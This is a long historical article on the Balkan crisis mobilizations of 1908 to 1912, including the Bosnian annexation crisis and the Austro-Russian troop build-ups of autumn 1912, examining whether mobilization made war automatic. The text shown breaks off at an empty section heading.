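# Balkan crisis mobilizations of 1908 to 1913 that were stood down without war

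## What mobilization was, and why it was thought to lead to war

Several times between 1908 and 1913, Austria-Hungary on one side and Russia and Serbia on the other raised their armies toward war strength, kept them there for weeks or months, and then sent the extra men home without fighting each other. The main episodes were the Bosnian annexation crisis of 1908–09, the Austro-Russian standoff in the winter of 1912–13, and two confrontations in 1913 over the borders of the new state of Albania, one with Montenegro about the town of Scutari and one with Serbia in October. These episodes bear on a long-standing explanation of the First World War, the claim of automatic war, that once one power mobilized, military procedures forced the others to follow and then to fight, whatever their governments wanted. The war began out of the next Balkan crisis, in July 1914.

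Europe's great powers were divided into two opposing groups. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance. France and Russia drew up a military convention in 1892, which took effect at the turn of 1894. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Neither agreement obliged Britain to fight, but the three powers became known as the Triple Entente. Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, belonged to neither group and looked to Russia for protection. Serbian nationalists wanted to unite the South Slavs in one state, but millions of them lived under Austro-Hungarian rule, many in Bosnia-Herzegovina, which Austria-Hungary had occupied since 1878. Relations between Serbia and Austria-Hungary were tolerable until a coup in Belgrade changed the dynasty in 1903. By 1906,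 as Samuel Williamson recounts in the encyclopedia *1914-1918-Online*, the two countries were in a trade war over pork. The Serbian question was whether Austria-Hungary would accept such a neighbour, and whether Russia would fight for Serbia if Austria-Hungary did not.

Five men recur in the story. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf became chief of the Austro-Hungarian General Staff in 1906. He called for war against Italy or Serbia so often that he lost the post in late 1911 for overstepping his authority, but he regained it a year later, when a major war seemed near. Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne, had secured Conrad's appointment but usually opposed the wars he proposed. Leopold Berchtold was Austro-Hungarian foreign minister from 1912, and Sergei Sazonov had been Russian foreign minister since 1910. Vladimir Kokovtsov was the Russian finance minister and, from 1911 to early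 1914, also chairman of the Council of Ministers, in effect prime minister.

### From peacetime army to attack

The continental armies of the time depended on conscription. A young man served for a few years, went home, and remained a reservist whom the army could recall. In peacetime, units were therefore well below their wartime size, and they had too few horses and wagons to campaign. An army had to go through several steps before it could attack, and a government could stop after most of them, though the disadvantages of stopping grew with each one.

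A government could strengthen its army without mobilizing. It could keep soldiers past the end of their term (retained conscripts) or call up reservists for practice (a trial mobilization), which gave the army more trained men while the practice lasted. The government could reverse either measure by sending the men home. Until it did, the treasury paid for them, and their farms and workshops lost their labor. Austria-Hungary built up its forces in this piecemeal way in 1912–13 and brought its southern units close to full strength. Williamson puts the cost at almost a year's regular budget.

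Mobilization proper meant recalling the reservists and collecting the horses and transport. Serhiy Choliy (2025), in *Functioning and evolution of the mobilization system*, reconstructs the procedure from the instructions and files of Galicia, the Austrian province that bordered Russia. The emperor's decree named the first day of mobilization, and officials scheduled every later task by counting days from it, midnight to midnight. Vienna sent the order by priority telegram, and telegraph clerks stayed on duty around the clock for up to 48 hours. County authorities then posted announcements in Polish, Ukrainian and German. A reservist had 24 hours to report to his assembly point and travelled there free by train or steamer. After the fourth day local officials listed the men who had not appeared and the owners who had not delivered their horses. The horses were due with the troops on the sixth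 day. By this timetable the cavalry would be ready between the third and fifth days, the infantry divisions between the fifth and eighth, and the second-line troops and militia between the tenth and fourteenth. These were the high command's ideal figures, and Choliy points out that the real pace depended on many small jobs done by village and county offices.

The army could also mobilize partially, calling up a single corps, a province, or one branch of the service. Printers used coloured paper and ink to distinguish the variants, such as green for a partial call-up of horses. In most districts a partial mobilization began with selected groups of men, but in Galicia it was to call up nearly all men liable for service. Galicia also summoned them by public announcement, while other regions sent personal notices. The difference between partial and general mobilization was therefore smallest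 in Galicia, the province that mattered most to Russia.

War with Russia would also have brought almost every emergency measure to Galicia. The army would have taken over the local administration, censors would have read the mail, and the authorities could have held people for up to eight days on suspicion alone. A full mobilization was therefore far more disruptive to call off than a larger garrison. Choliy observes that ordinary people learned the routine of mobilization from the several "trial" or partial mobilizations that Austria-Hungary carried out during the annexation crisis and the Balkan Wars.

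Mobilized units were still in or near their home districts. Concentration, a separate step, moved them by rail to the frontier from which they would fight. Staff officers worked out the train schedules in advance because hundreds of thousands of men had to share a few lines. They could halt or redirect trains, but any change disrupted the traffic behind it, and later changes caused longer delays. An army that was still unloading, or that had gone to the wrong frontier, was also vulnerable to attack. Even so, a government could reverse any of these steps until its troops crossed the frontier.

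### Austria-Hungary's war cases

Austria-Hungary had more possible enemies than any other great power, and its General Staff could not know in advance which it would have to fight. Conrad's staff therefore prepared separate plans, as Kronenbitter explains in *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)* (2016): Case I for war with Italy, Case R for Russia, Case B for Serbia, and a combined case for Russia and Serbia. To keep the choice open as long as possible, the planners divided the field army, which had 48.5 infantry divisions in the 1914 plans, into three groups.

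| Group | Composition | Infantry divisions | Possible opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Group Balkan | Corps from Croatia, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Dalmatia | 8 | Serbia and Montenegro |
| A-Group | The main body of the army | At least 28 | Russia or Italy |
| B-Group | Two Hungarian and two Bohemian corps | The remainder, about 12 | Serbia or Russia |

The Balkan group could defend the southern provinces, but it needed reinforcements to invade Serbia. These were to come from B-Group, which could be sent to either front. If B-Group went south, however, it would be unavailable in Galicia, where the army already expected Russia to outnumber it. Before making any serious move against Serbia, the army therefore had to guess whether Russia would fight.

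That guess became more dangerous during the period. Austro-Hungarian planners had long relied on deploying faster than the Russians, and in 1908 the Russian army was still weak from its defeat by Japan three years earlier. By 1912, according to Kronenbitter, Russia had rebuilt its forces so far that Austria-Hungary's speed and training no longer made up for its smaller numbers, and better Russian railways had removed most of the Austro-Hungarian head start.

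Conrad maintained that the swing group, B-Group, gave him some leeway. Rauchensteiner reports in *The First World War* (2014) that Conrad repeatedly told the political leadership he had to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would join a war against Serbia. Until then the army could stop or reroute the transports without much delay. After that day a change of direction would cause delays, because the railways had to carry A-Group to Galicia before they could bring B-Group up from the south. In 1914 B-Group reached Galicia too late to affect the opening battles. Kronenbitter blames mainly the politicians' late decision, but also the rigid train schedules. Conrad's deadline limited how long he could wait before choosing an enemy, but it did not oblige him to attack.

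### The claim of automatic war

The best-known statement of the claim dates from the negotiations for the Franco-Russian alliance. In August 1892 General Raoul de Boisdeffre, who negotiated for the French army, told Tsar Alexander III that mobilization was war, and the Tsar answered that he understood it the same way. Under the convention that the two general staffs signed that month, if the Triple Alliance or any one of its members mobilized, France and Russia "shall mobilize immediately and simultaneously all their forces" (in the translation that W. W. Norton prints) and move them as close as possible to their frontiers. They were to do so at the first news, without consulting each other. Read literally, the clause required France and Russia to mobilize all their forces even if Austria-Hungary mobilized against Serbia alone.

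Even so, the text kept mobilization and war separate. The mobilization clause provided for moving the troops as far as the frontier. The duty to fight was in a different article and applied when Germany, or another member of the Triple Alliance with German support, attacked. The soldiers, however, treated the two as one. In talks the previous summer, Boisdeffre and his Russian counterpart had agreed to begin the war on the first day of their own mobilization if the Triple Alliance committed an act of aggression.

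War is fully automatic only if four conditions hold at once. If any of them fails, governments have a point at which they can stop.

The argument that mobilization leads to war requires that moving first bring a large advantage. In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that the size of that advantage depends on three things: how well a state can hide its preparations, how far a head start changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio allows it to take or hold. The advantage is small if the other side detects the call-up within hours, or if it can defend itself well with fewer men. Many commanders nevertheless thought the advantage was enormous. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, warned his government in July 1914 that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. But in the same crisis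 the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, at one point thought Germany could wait to mobilize until two or three days after Russia, since it would still finish sooner.

Fear of moving second is a preemptive motive for war: a government strikes because it believes its opponent is about to. This is easy to confuse with a preventive motive, where a government prefers to fight now because it expects its position to be worse in later years. Conrad argued for preventive war in quiet years as well as in crises. If Emperor Francis Joseph had accepted his argument, mobilization would have come before the war without causing it.

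The argument that mobilization leads to war assumes that the opponent must answer at once. The Franco-Russian convention of 1892 made this a treaty duty, but whether governments did so in practice has to be checked against the record. A government breaks the sequence if it knows its neighbour has called up reservists and still waits, replies with a smaller measure or opens negotiations. Keeping conscripts past their term can make waiting safer, since a state with more trained men already in the ranks can cover its frontier while it decides whether to call up its reservists.

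The claim that nobody can pause a mobilization could mean that the men cannot be sent home, held where they are, or redirected against another enemy. Rail schedules mainly hindered redirection, as with the Austro-Hungarian swing group. Russian generals raised a similar difficulty in 1914 when they told ministers that a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary would disrupt any later general one. Van Evera thinks they probably overstated the problem, since they considered a partial mobilization dangerous for other reasons. In any case, their objection was about enlarging a mobilization, and an army that cannot easily do that may still be able to end one.

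The last condition is that full mobilization must lead straight into attack. German plans came closest to meeting it. They sent units of the standing army into Belgium and Luxembourg as soon as the order went out, chiefly to capture the fortress of Liège and its railway junction before the Belgians could prepare a defence. Austrian and Russian plans also called for early offensives, but their armies could mobilize and then wait at the frontier while diplomats talked. Neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia ordered a general mobilization between 1908 and 1913, so the crises of those years provide much less direct evidence about this condition than about the other three.

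## The Bosnian annexation crisis, October 1908 to March 1909

Austria-Hungary had occupied and administered Bosnia-Herzegovina since 1878 under Article 25 of the Treaty of Berlin, but the Ottoman sultan remained sovereign. The treaty also allowed it to keep troops in the Sanjak of Novi Pazar, a strip of Ottoman land that separated Serbia from Montenegro. In July 1908 the Young Turk revolution brought constitutional government back to the Ottoman Empire. According to 1914-1918-online's *Bosnian Crisis*, politicians in Vienna feared that the new rulers would try to restore Ottoman power in Bosnia-Herzegovina, and that Bosnia would send deputies to the Ottoman parliament. They also wanted to contain the South Slav movement.

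The foreign minister, Alois von Aehrenthal, approached Russia first, meeting his Russian counterpart, Alexander Izvolsky, at Buchlau castle in Moravia in mid-September. Izvolsky accepted the annexation in principle and hoped for Austro-Hungarian goodwill in return when Russia asked to send warships through the Turkish Straits. The two men later disagreed about the rest of the conversation. Izvolsky maintained that an international conference had to come first and that Aehrenthal had not told him the date. Emperor Francis Joseph proclaimed the annexation on 5 October, and the news reached Belgrade the next morning. Izvolsky denounced the annexation and demanded a conference. Austria-Hungary gave up its rights in the Sanjak at the same time, so one of its mountain brigades was marching home from there as the crisis began.

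### The Serbian and Montenegrin call-ups

Serbian nationalists wanted war, but Manojlovic (1997), in *Defense of National Interest and Sovereignty*, argues from Serbian archives that the government worried mainly about an Austro-Hungarian invasion or a coup at home. The foreign minister, Milovan Milovanović, had already asked the war minister, Stepa Stepanović, whether the army could fight. Stepanović answered that he could arm and supply at most 40,000 men, and for only fifteen days. Milovanović, who told parliament that a war would be suicide, therefore asked the great powers for compensation, above all a strip of territory that would give Serbia a common border with Montenegro.

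He and Stepanović still called up 20,000 reservists in the first days of the crisis, roughly doubling the army. On 11 October he told his envoys to describe this as a normal precaution for defence and domestic order, and the next day parliament voted a war credit of 16 million dinars.

The Austro-Hungarian General Staff believed the call-up was much larger. Conrad's memoir *Aus meiner Dienstzeit 1906-1918* (1921) reproduces many of the reports and letters of these months. On 7 October his office heard of a partial mobilization in Serbia, supposedly ordered for fear of an uprising there. On 13 October he told Aehrenthal that Serbia was mobilizing its entire first and second levy, which he reckoned at ten divisions and 120,000 men, six times the number Manojlovic gives.

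The lower figure is more plausible for the autumn, given how few men Stepanović could supply. Some of the gap may come from how Serbia trained its reservists. The German cavalry captain von Witzleben reported in an early 1909 article, *Die gegenwärtige militärische Lage Österreich-Ungarns gegen Serbien und Montenegro*, that they had been attending four-week exercises since October. If they came in successive groups, Serbia trained many more men than it had under arms on any one day. This would have been a trial mobilization rather than a full one. In March, Conrad told the Emperor that Serbia mobilized little by little, not in one continuous operation, which is hard to reconcile with his own report of 13 October.

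Even this effort strained the Serbian state. In December Stepanović asked for another 10 million dinars, and he resigned on the 29th with the request still pending. Parliament had been demanding a tougher foreign policy, but it did no real work on the request until the end of February. By March the Austro-Hungarian general Marian Varešanin put Serbia's military spending at 90 million dinars. He worried that the public would demand some success for the money and push the dynasty into war.

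Montenegro could assemble its men faster. Conrad wrote on 18 October that it had armed every man fit to fight and could gather these men at any point on the frontier within two or three days. He estimated its strength at 30,000 men. He also had reports that Montenegro was moving guns into position above Cattaro, an Austro-Hungarian port in southern Dalmatia.

### The "brown" reinforcement and the "yellow" mobilization

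The Austro-Hungarian army was poorly prepared for an attack in October. Its third-year conscripts had gone on leave, and their replacements had only begun training. Infantry Regiment 82 could field just 400 rifles. The army had 46 battalions in Bosnia, Herzegovina and Dalmatia, the provinces most exposed to attack.

Conrad's staff had divided the build-up into two stages, named after the colour of the paper in the instruction booklets. The "brown mobilization" would send 29 more battalions to the three provinces in two instalments, then bring the units there to war strength. The army was to carry it out inconspicuously, without interrupting ordinary rail traffic, so it had to begin early. The "yellow mobilization" would call up all the forces intended for a war against Serbia and Montenegro. Conrad considered the brown stage an indispensable preparation for the yellow one, but the government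 could order the brown stage without ever ordering the yellow.

In mid-October Francis Joseph approved the first brown instalment of fifteen battalions and a cavalry squadron, and the army completed the transfer by mid-December. Conrad gives company strength in the region as 133 to 151 officers and men, so fifteen battalions of four companies each would have had 8,000 to 9,000 men. The remaining fourteen battalions and the increase to war strength followed only in spring 1909.

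Estimates of the total winter garrison differ widely. Von Witzleben put the Sarajevo corps alone at about 60,000 men, with some 30,000 on the Drina, the river between Bosnia and Serbia. At Conrad's company strengths, the 61 battalions then in the region would have had only 32,000 to 37,000 infantry, excluding artillery and other troops. Von Witzleben's total fits better with battalions close to war strength, but the battalions did not reach that level until the spring.

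| Measure | Date | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian call-up | From October 1908 | 20,000 reservists (Manojlovic); up to 120,000 men implied by Conrad's reports | Carried out, probably near the lower figure in the autumn |
| Arming of Montenegro | October 1908 | About 30,000 men (Conrad's estimate) | Weapons issued; no attack |
| Brown mobilization, first instalment | Mid-October to mid-December 1908 | 15 battalions and 1 squadron | Carried out |
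| Brown mobilization, second instalment | Spring 1909 | 14 battalions, and units in the region raised to war strength | Carried out |
| Yellow mobilization | Plans revised from October 1908 | About 246,000 combat troops | Never carried out |

Austria-Hungary also took smaller steps. The Danube flotilla reached Peterwardein, upstream from Belgrade, on the evening of 9 October, because the navy feared that low water would soon block the way. The fleet formed a winter squadron and stationed part of it on the Dalmatian coast. On 14 October the Emperor's military chancellery told the war minister to have every mobilization document ready, including the order itself.

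The Austro-Hungarian army could not keep its measures secret, although secrecy would have made a first move more valuable. Von Witzleben complained that anyone could follow the measures in detail in the Hungarian newspapers. Soldiers who had received Christmas presents published a note of thanks from which a reader could reconstruct the order of battle of the Sarajevo corps. Serbian agents in Bosnia reported more than 8,000 soldiers along the Drina, and Serbian officers heard rumours of rafts piling up opposite Belgrade. On 18 November the Serbian government asked the great powers to restrain Vienna. None considered the movements threatening enough to act on, and Izvolsky told the Serbs to pull back their own troops.

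Austria-Hungary did not match the Serbian call-up. Its General Staff had reported that a hostile neighbour had fully mobilized, yet its government responded with only fifteen battalions over two months. This is good evidence against the idea that a state must answer a mobilization immediately, especially since the reports exaggerated what Serbia had done. However, waiting was fairly safe because Serbia could not have defeated Austria-Hungary, though it might have raided eastern Bosnia or stirred up a revolt there.

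### Why Conrad wanted war and Aehrenthal did not

Conrad's plan of 6 October depended on the intentions of Italy, Austria-Hungary's ally and rival. If Italy meant to attack, the army should mobilize completely and strike Italy first. If not, it should mobilize against Serbia only and invade from two sides, across the lower Drina and from north of Belgrade. A quick victory would free those troops in case Italy changed its mind. For a war that included Italy, he assigned 57,000 men against Montenegro, 189,000 against Serbia and 520,000 against Italy. He assigned none against Russia, and the force facing Italy included the corps normally stationed in Galicia, on the Russian border. Conrad assumed that Russia was too unprepared, and too worried about Germany, to intervene, especially if Vienna was accommodating about the Straits.

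Conrad wanted to use this opportunity while it lasted. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, he considered Russia, Italy and France unready for war, thought Britain did not want one, and counted Romania as an ally. His reasoning was mostly preventive, although Rauchensteiner calls the war he proposed pre-emptive. Conrad expected the South Slavs to form a single state sooner or later, and he wanted the monarchy to unite them under its own control. He therefore thought war with Serbia was unavoidable and would become harder with each year of delay. On 18 February 1909 he told Aehrenthal that it would have been much easier to fight in 1908 and that they should at least do so now, because Serbia planned to be ready by May.

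His memoirs came out after the empire had collapsed, when he had every reason to show that he had been right. The letters he prints in them are more useful, and they show that he was in less of a hurry than his arguments suggest. In mid-February he wrote in one that mobilization should, if possible, wait until March. His staff's new war plans took effect on 1 March.

Aehrenthal wanted to humble Serbia without going to war. Rauchensteiner writes that Aehrenthal repeatedly ruled out an offensive war and felt sure that the Emperor and the heir would agree. On 18 February he laid out his diplomatic timetable for Conrad. He would conclude the settlement with the Ottoman Empire, wait for the Italian elections in the first half of March, and obtain the German chancellor's answer about German support. He would negotiate with Serbia only after that, and if the Serbs refused his terms, the reinforcements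 would leave a few days later.

Conrad objected to this sequence. The troops needed nine or ten days to arrive, or two weeks by a later estimate, and he wanted them in place before a general call-up against Serbia began. On 12 March he told the Emperor in person that sending fourteen battalions south would not give the hostile powers a reason to fight, and that they would fight anyway if they wanted war. He argued that Serbia and Montenegro would either give way faster or attack, in which case the troops were overdue. He left out the possibility that the reinforcements themselves would frighten Serbia into attacking.

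Francis Joseph agreed with the reasoning but would not commit himself. In February he had approved the reinforcements, to start early in March, but on 1 March he postponed them. At the audience of 12 March he promised a decision in two or three days, but said he had to consider Germany and could not ask too much of it. Manojlovic places the increase to war strength in the same days, so the order probably dates from around mid-March. By then Conrad had complained that the army would soon need Aehrenthal's permission to send a rifle from Vienna to Cattaro.

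Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne, also disappointed Conrad. On 3 March the archduke favoured war and asked about every detail of the deployment, but on 12 March he told Varešanin that he opposed a war and expected a peaceful settlement. Conrad blamed the archduke's wife, who had joined her husband in Vienna in the meantime, but his only evidence was the timing.

A government looking for war could also have found pretexts. Early in March someone on the Serbian bank of the Drina shot dead an Austro-Hungarian post commander named Kovačević, and reports arrived that Serbia was mobilizing its Drina division. Conrad passed this news to Aehrenthal, who on 9 March again refused to send the reinforcements.

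### Why Russia did not mobilize

In March 1906 the Russian chief of staff, General Fyodor Palitsyn, estimated that his army would need three and a half years to recover fully from the war with Japan, provided there was enough money to keep the arms factories working. By that estimate, the army would not fully recover until the autumn of 1909, half a year after the crisis ended.

Russian diplomats were open with Serbia about this weakness. Nikola Pašić, the leader of Serbia's Radical Party, went to St Petersburg in October to ask for help. On 30 October he telegraphed home Izvolsky's warning that Russia "cannot and will not in any circumstances be dragged into war" over Bosnia. During the winter Izvolsky threatened Austria-Hungary with a Russian mobilization, but Aehrenthal thought the threat was a bluff, especially because he expected Germany to declare that it would mobilize as soon as Russia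 did. Manojlovic recounts that on 13 March 1909 Izvolsky and the rest of the Russian government concluded that Russia could not fight a war over the crisis.

Russia could not count on France either. The alliance of 1892 had left unresolved a disagreement about which enemy mattered most. *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914* (Luntinen, 1984) describes how the Russian chief of staff insisted during the negotiations on throwing his main force against Austria-Hungary, because he expected its Slav soldiers to refuse to fight and the empire to fall apart. The French wanted Russia to send as many troops as possible against Germany, and in later years they tried to avoid their obligations in a purely Austro-Russian war. The French foreign minister, Stephen Pichon, followed the same policy in 1908. He told Milovanović on 2 November that France sympathized with Serbia but would not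 coerce Austria-Hungary, and he suggested that Serbia settle for economic concessions, perhaps a railway to the Adriatic.

Britain also limited itself to diplomacy. Its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, promised to support Serbia's territorial claims for as long as Russia did, but not with force. By contrast, the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, had told Vienna on 30 October that Germany would share responsibility for whatever Austria-Hungary decided and would give military help if necessary, according to Rauchensteiner in *The First World War*. In December Bülow also agreed that the two countries' chiefs of staff should write to each other about how to combine their plans.

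The crisis is a weak test of the claim of automatic war, because Russia was in no condition to fight in 1909. It could not have turned a head start into a successful offensive, and mobilizing would have exposed its weakness and might have brought in Germany. Its restraint is therefore poor evidence of what it would do once its army had recovered. The crisis does show that the military clause of the Franco-Russian convention did not take effect automatically, since neither France nor Russia mobilized when Austria-Hungary brought units to war strength on the Serbian border. But Austria-Hungary had not mobilized its whole army, so both governments could treat the clause as not yet triggered.

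### The German note and Serbia's climb-down

Aehrenthal reached a settlement with the Ottoman Empire on 26 February 1909. Austria-Hungary paid 2.5 million pounds, and the Ottoman government accepted the loss of the provinces. The Ottoman Empire had the strongest legal complaint against the annexation, so its acceptance left little reason for a conference and freed Aehrenthal to deal with Serbia. On 27 February Izvolsky advised the Serbian government to give up its territorial demands.

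On 5 March the Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade, Count Forgách, announced that his government would let the trade treaty with Serbia lapse on 31 March unless Serbia changed its policy. Five days later Milovanović sent the great powers a declaration that renounced all compensation and left the question to them. Aehrenthal rejected it because Serbia had not addressed it to Vienna and had not recognized his agreement with the Ottomans. Serbia's second reply, on 15 March, treated the trade treaty as a separate matter and offended even the powers that sympathized with Serbia. Aehrenthal decided not to answer until the reinforcement was complete, so the extra battalions now put pressure on Serbia as well as protecting Bosnia.

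Grey tried to resolve the crisis by offering to draft a Serbian declaration himself. Aehrenthal accepted the idea but required the text to mention disarmament. They were still working on the wording when Germany intervened. On 21 March Bülow instructed his ambassador in St Petersburg to ask Izvolsky whether Russia would agree, without reservation, to the abolition of Article 25. Izvolsky had to answer yes or no, and Germany would treat an evasive answer as a refusal. If he refused, Germany would stop mediating and hold him responsible for whatever followed.

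The note left Austria-Hungary free to attack Serbia with German support, though it did not threaten war outright. Manojlovic adds that Bülow threatened to publish papers about the Buchlau meeting, which would have embarrassed Izvolsky because he had concealed his bargain from most of his government. Izvolsky accepted by 23 March, a public defeat for Russia that its leaders remembered as a humiliation. The Russian government had ruled out war eight days before Bülow sent the note, so the note's effect was to force Russia to abandon Serbia's case at once, before Grey had finished his negotiations.

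Britain refused a similar demand a few days later. Grey would recognize the annexation only after Austria-Hungary had settled its dispute with Serbia peacefully. Aehrenthal then had to choose between continuing the talks and using force, and on 28 March, after seeing the Emperor, he decided to continue the talks. Manojlovic summarizes a 1937 book on the annexation by the historian Bernadotte Schmitt, who credited the peace partly to German backing for Austria-Hungary but more to British diplomacy. Manojlovic puts more weight on the Serbian government, which had considered war hopeless from the start and was looking for a way to retreat without being overthrown.

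The great powers' representatives presented the agreed text in Belgrade on 30 March, and Serbia issued it as its own declaration the next day. Serbia acknowledged that the annexation had not infringed its rights, and promised to stop opposing it and to live on good terms with Austria-Hungary. It also agreed to return its army to the size, organization and distribution of spring 1908, and to disarm its volunteers and irregular bands. Aehrenthal promised in return to respect Serbia's independence and territory. The Serbian public, which had thrown stones at the foreign ministry in October, hardly reacted. The newspapers were full of stories about Crown Prince George, who had just given up his claim to the throne after the death of a servant he was rumoured to have pushed down the stairs.

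Austria-Hungary brought its southern units back to peacetime strength, but the garrison remained larger than before the crisis. In late November Francis Joseph had agreed in principle to station fifteen additional battalions in the region permanently. Serbia did not keep its promise about the irregulars. Narodna Odbrana, a nationalist society founded in October 1908, had spied on Austro-Hungarian troops in Bosnia throughout the crisis. On 5 May 1909 Milovanović received, through his own war ministry, a new report from the society's leaders on Austro-Hungarian troop movements.

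## Autumn 1912: Russia keeps its conscripts, Austria-Hungary reinforces, and the Tsar withdraws a mobilization order

On 30 September 1912 the Russian army began a trial mobilization in Russian Poland, the western bulge of the empire between Germany and Austria-Hungary. It recalled probably 50,000 to 60,000 reservists, and the government presented this as a routine exercise planned well in advance. On the same day Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro, which had formed the Balkan League earlier that year, mobilized against the Ottoman Empire.

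The army had ordinary reasons to practise in Poland. In 1910 it had begun assigning reservists to units near their homes. Lieutenant-Colonel Janin, whom the French general staff sent to study the Russian army that winter, reported that the men now had shorter journeys and the army mobilized faster. His reports, which Luntinen found in the French archives, also say that several corps still depended on a single railway line and that Russian officers distrusted the Poles and Jews who made up much of the local population. A practice call-up would show whether Polish and Jewish reservists came when summoned. But a government that wanted to warn Austria-Hungary discreetly could have chosen the same measure and given the same explanation, so the exercise alone is weak evidence of Russian intentions.

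The Balkan League's intentions were clearer. Nekljudov (1920), in *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917*, recalls that every diplomat in Sofia, where he was the Russian envoy, understood at once that the Bulgarian mobilization meant war. The governments of the great powers did not, and they sent warnings and appeals for several days. On the fourth or fifth day they finally instructed their envoys to promise reforms in the Ottoman provinces and to announce that the powers would allow no territorial change at Ottoman expense, even if the allies won. Montenegro declared war on 8 October, and the other three allies were fighting within ten days. Mobilization led straight to war in this case, but it did not force unwilling governments to fight, because the allies had already decided on war and called up their armies for that purpose.

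The allies won quickly. The Bulgarians drove the Ottoman army back to the Chatalja lines, the defences outside Constantinople, and the Serbs pushed towards the Adriatic, where they wanted a port. Austria-Hungary wanted an independent Albania on that coast, with borders that would keep Serbia from the sea. Russia supported the Serbian claim in negotiations but would not promise to fight for it. According to *The First World War*, the Russian envoy in Belgrade, Nikolai Hartwig, exceeded his instructions and suggested to the Serbs that Russia would also support them in a war with Austria-Hungary.

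### The conscripts who stayed

Russian infantrymen served for three years, and the oldest class normally went home in the autumn. The recruits who replaced it needed months of training, so the army was usually at its weakest in early winter. In autumn 1912 the government kept the oldest class in the ranks, probably 350,000 to 400,000 men across the empire.

Gusev (2019), in *Да ли су Руси желели рат?* ("Did the Russians want war?"), writes that the retained men brought the troops in the western military districts up to wartime numbers. A fourth class on top of three would add about a third to the infantry, but the units still lacked many of a mobilized army's horses and wagons, so they were less ready to march than their numbers suggested. In its annual report for 1912, the war ministry explained the measure by citing the worrying political situation and the possibility of armed conflict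 with the states of the Triple Alliance. This explanation was much franker than the one given for the trial mobilization, and it included Germany, although Russia's dispute was with Austria-Hungary.

Around 10 November the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, also asked Kokovtsov, the head of the government, for 63 million roubles to strengthen the front facing Austria-Hungary, and added that Nicholas II had already approved the request. Kokovtsov could not stop him, because the war minister answered to the Tsar. At the Council of Ministers three days later, Kokovtsov argued that the great powers were looking for a peaceful solution and that Russia should not treat war as certain. The council granted the money anyway, although Sukhomlinov had obviously put the request together in a hurry. The sum was large even for war preparations. A 1913 regulation put the cost of preparatory measures on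 the entire western border at around 50 million roubles (Sergeev 2014, *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*).

These dates assume that Gusev uses the Russian calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one. He dates the request to 28 October and the council meeting to 31 October. He also says that Russian public figures met on 11 October and demanded that the Balkan peoples receive the fruits of their victories. Only Montenegro had entered the war by 11 October in the Western calendar, so the Russian calendar fits better. The choice of calendar also affects a more important question, discussed below, about what happened when the Tsar consulted his ministers.

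Police reports suggest that many soldiers accepted the longer service, and some welcomed it. In Ryazan and Yaroslavl, officers spoke openly for war because they expected promotions and medals. In Odessa, retained soldiers and reservists said they wanted to fight. The nationalist deputy Vladimir Purishkevich told the Duma, the Russian parliament, that men in Kiev had cheered loudly when General Ivanov announced that they would stay in barracks. But in Smolensk, a rumour spread among reservists that they should not obey a call-up.

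Gusev attributes this difference to the reservists' return to civilian life, where they were no longer under military discipline and most were workers or peasants. If he is right, keeping soldiers in the ranks was less politically risky for the government than calling up men from home would have been. The police reports are uncertain evidence, however, because the agents often let their own opinions show. Interior ministry officials who summarized the public mood for the Tsar also changed the emphasis from draft to draft, sometimes in favour of war and sometimes against it.

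### Austria-Hungary reinforces Galicia and then Bosnia

Austria-Hungary responded about six weeks after the trial mobilization. From mid-November it called up reservists for the three army corps in Galicia, headquartered in Kraków, Przemyśl and Lemberg, and raised them from just under 60,000 men to nearly 100,000. On 7 December Francis Joseph agreed to bring the XV and XVI Corps in Bosnia, Herzegovina and Dalmatia to readiness for war, which raised them from 40,000 to 100,000 men. *The First World War* distinguishes this measure from a mobilization, but it was much larger than the first reinforcement of the same region in 1908.

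| Measure | Date in 1912 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Russian trial mobilization in Poland | From 30 September | Probably 50,000 to 60,000 reservists |
| Russian retention of the oldest conscript class | Autumn | Probably 350,000 to 400,000 men across the empire |
| Austro-Hungarian reinforcement of Galicia | From mid-November | From just under 60,000 to nearly 100,000 men |
| Austro-Hungarian reinforcement of Bosnia, Herzegovina and Dalmatia | From 7 December | From 40,000 to 100,000 men |

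The political scientist Jack Levy and the historian William Mulligan put the number of troops on the two frontiers at over 600,000. This must be the total strength rather than the increase. The five Austro-Hungarian corps in the table gained about 100,000 men, so Russia would have had to add half a million on the frontier for the increase to exceed 600,000. That is more than its entire retained class, many of whom were serving in the interior, the Caucasus or Siberia.

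The figure is plausible as a total. Janin counted 260,000 Russian soldiers in the Warsaw and Vilna districts in peacetime, and a retained class would have brought them to nearly 350,000. The five Austro-Hungarian corps add 200,000. The Russian troops in the Kiev district, opposite eastern Galicia, would more than make up the rest. This calculation is approximate because Janin's count dates from 1911 and some of the troops he counted faced Germany.

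The six-week delay is limited evidence against the claim that a state must answer its neighbour's call-up at once, because the Russian exercise involved only a small part of a very large army. Waiting that long after a full Russian mobilization would have been far more dangerous. According to Sergeev, the Russian General Staff estimated that its own army needed sixteen to eighteen days to mobilize in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913, excluding troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan, who would take forty days to arrive. It expected Austria-Hungary to need sixteen days and Germany twelve. Russian intelligence estimated that Austria-Hungary had 625 to 673 battalions, against 728 on Russia's south-western front.

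On these figures, neither army could count on an easy victory by starting a few days early. The retained conscripts did shorten the first stage of a Russian campaign. In 1911 Janin listed seven infantry and five cavalry divisions that were to cover the Austro-Hungarian border. They could be in place by the eighth day, while the main body would need until the twenty-third. The extra men made it safer for the government to wait behind these divisions, but they would also have helped in an early attack. An observer in Galicia could not tell from their number which Russia intended.

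### What each side could see

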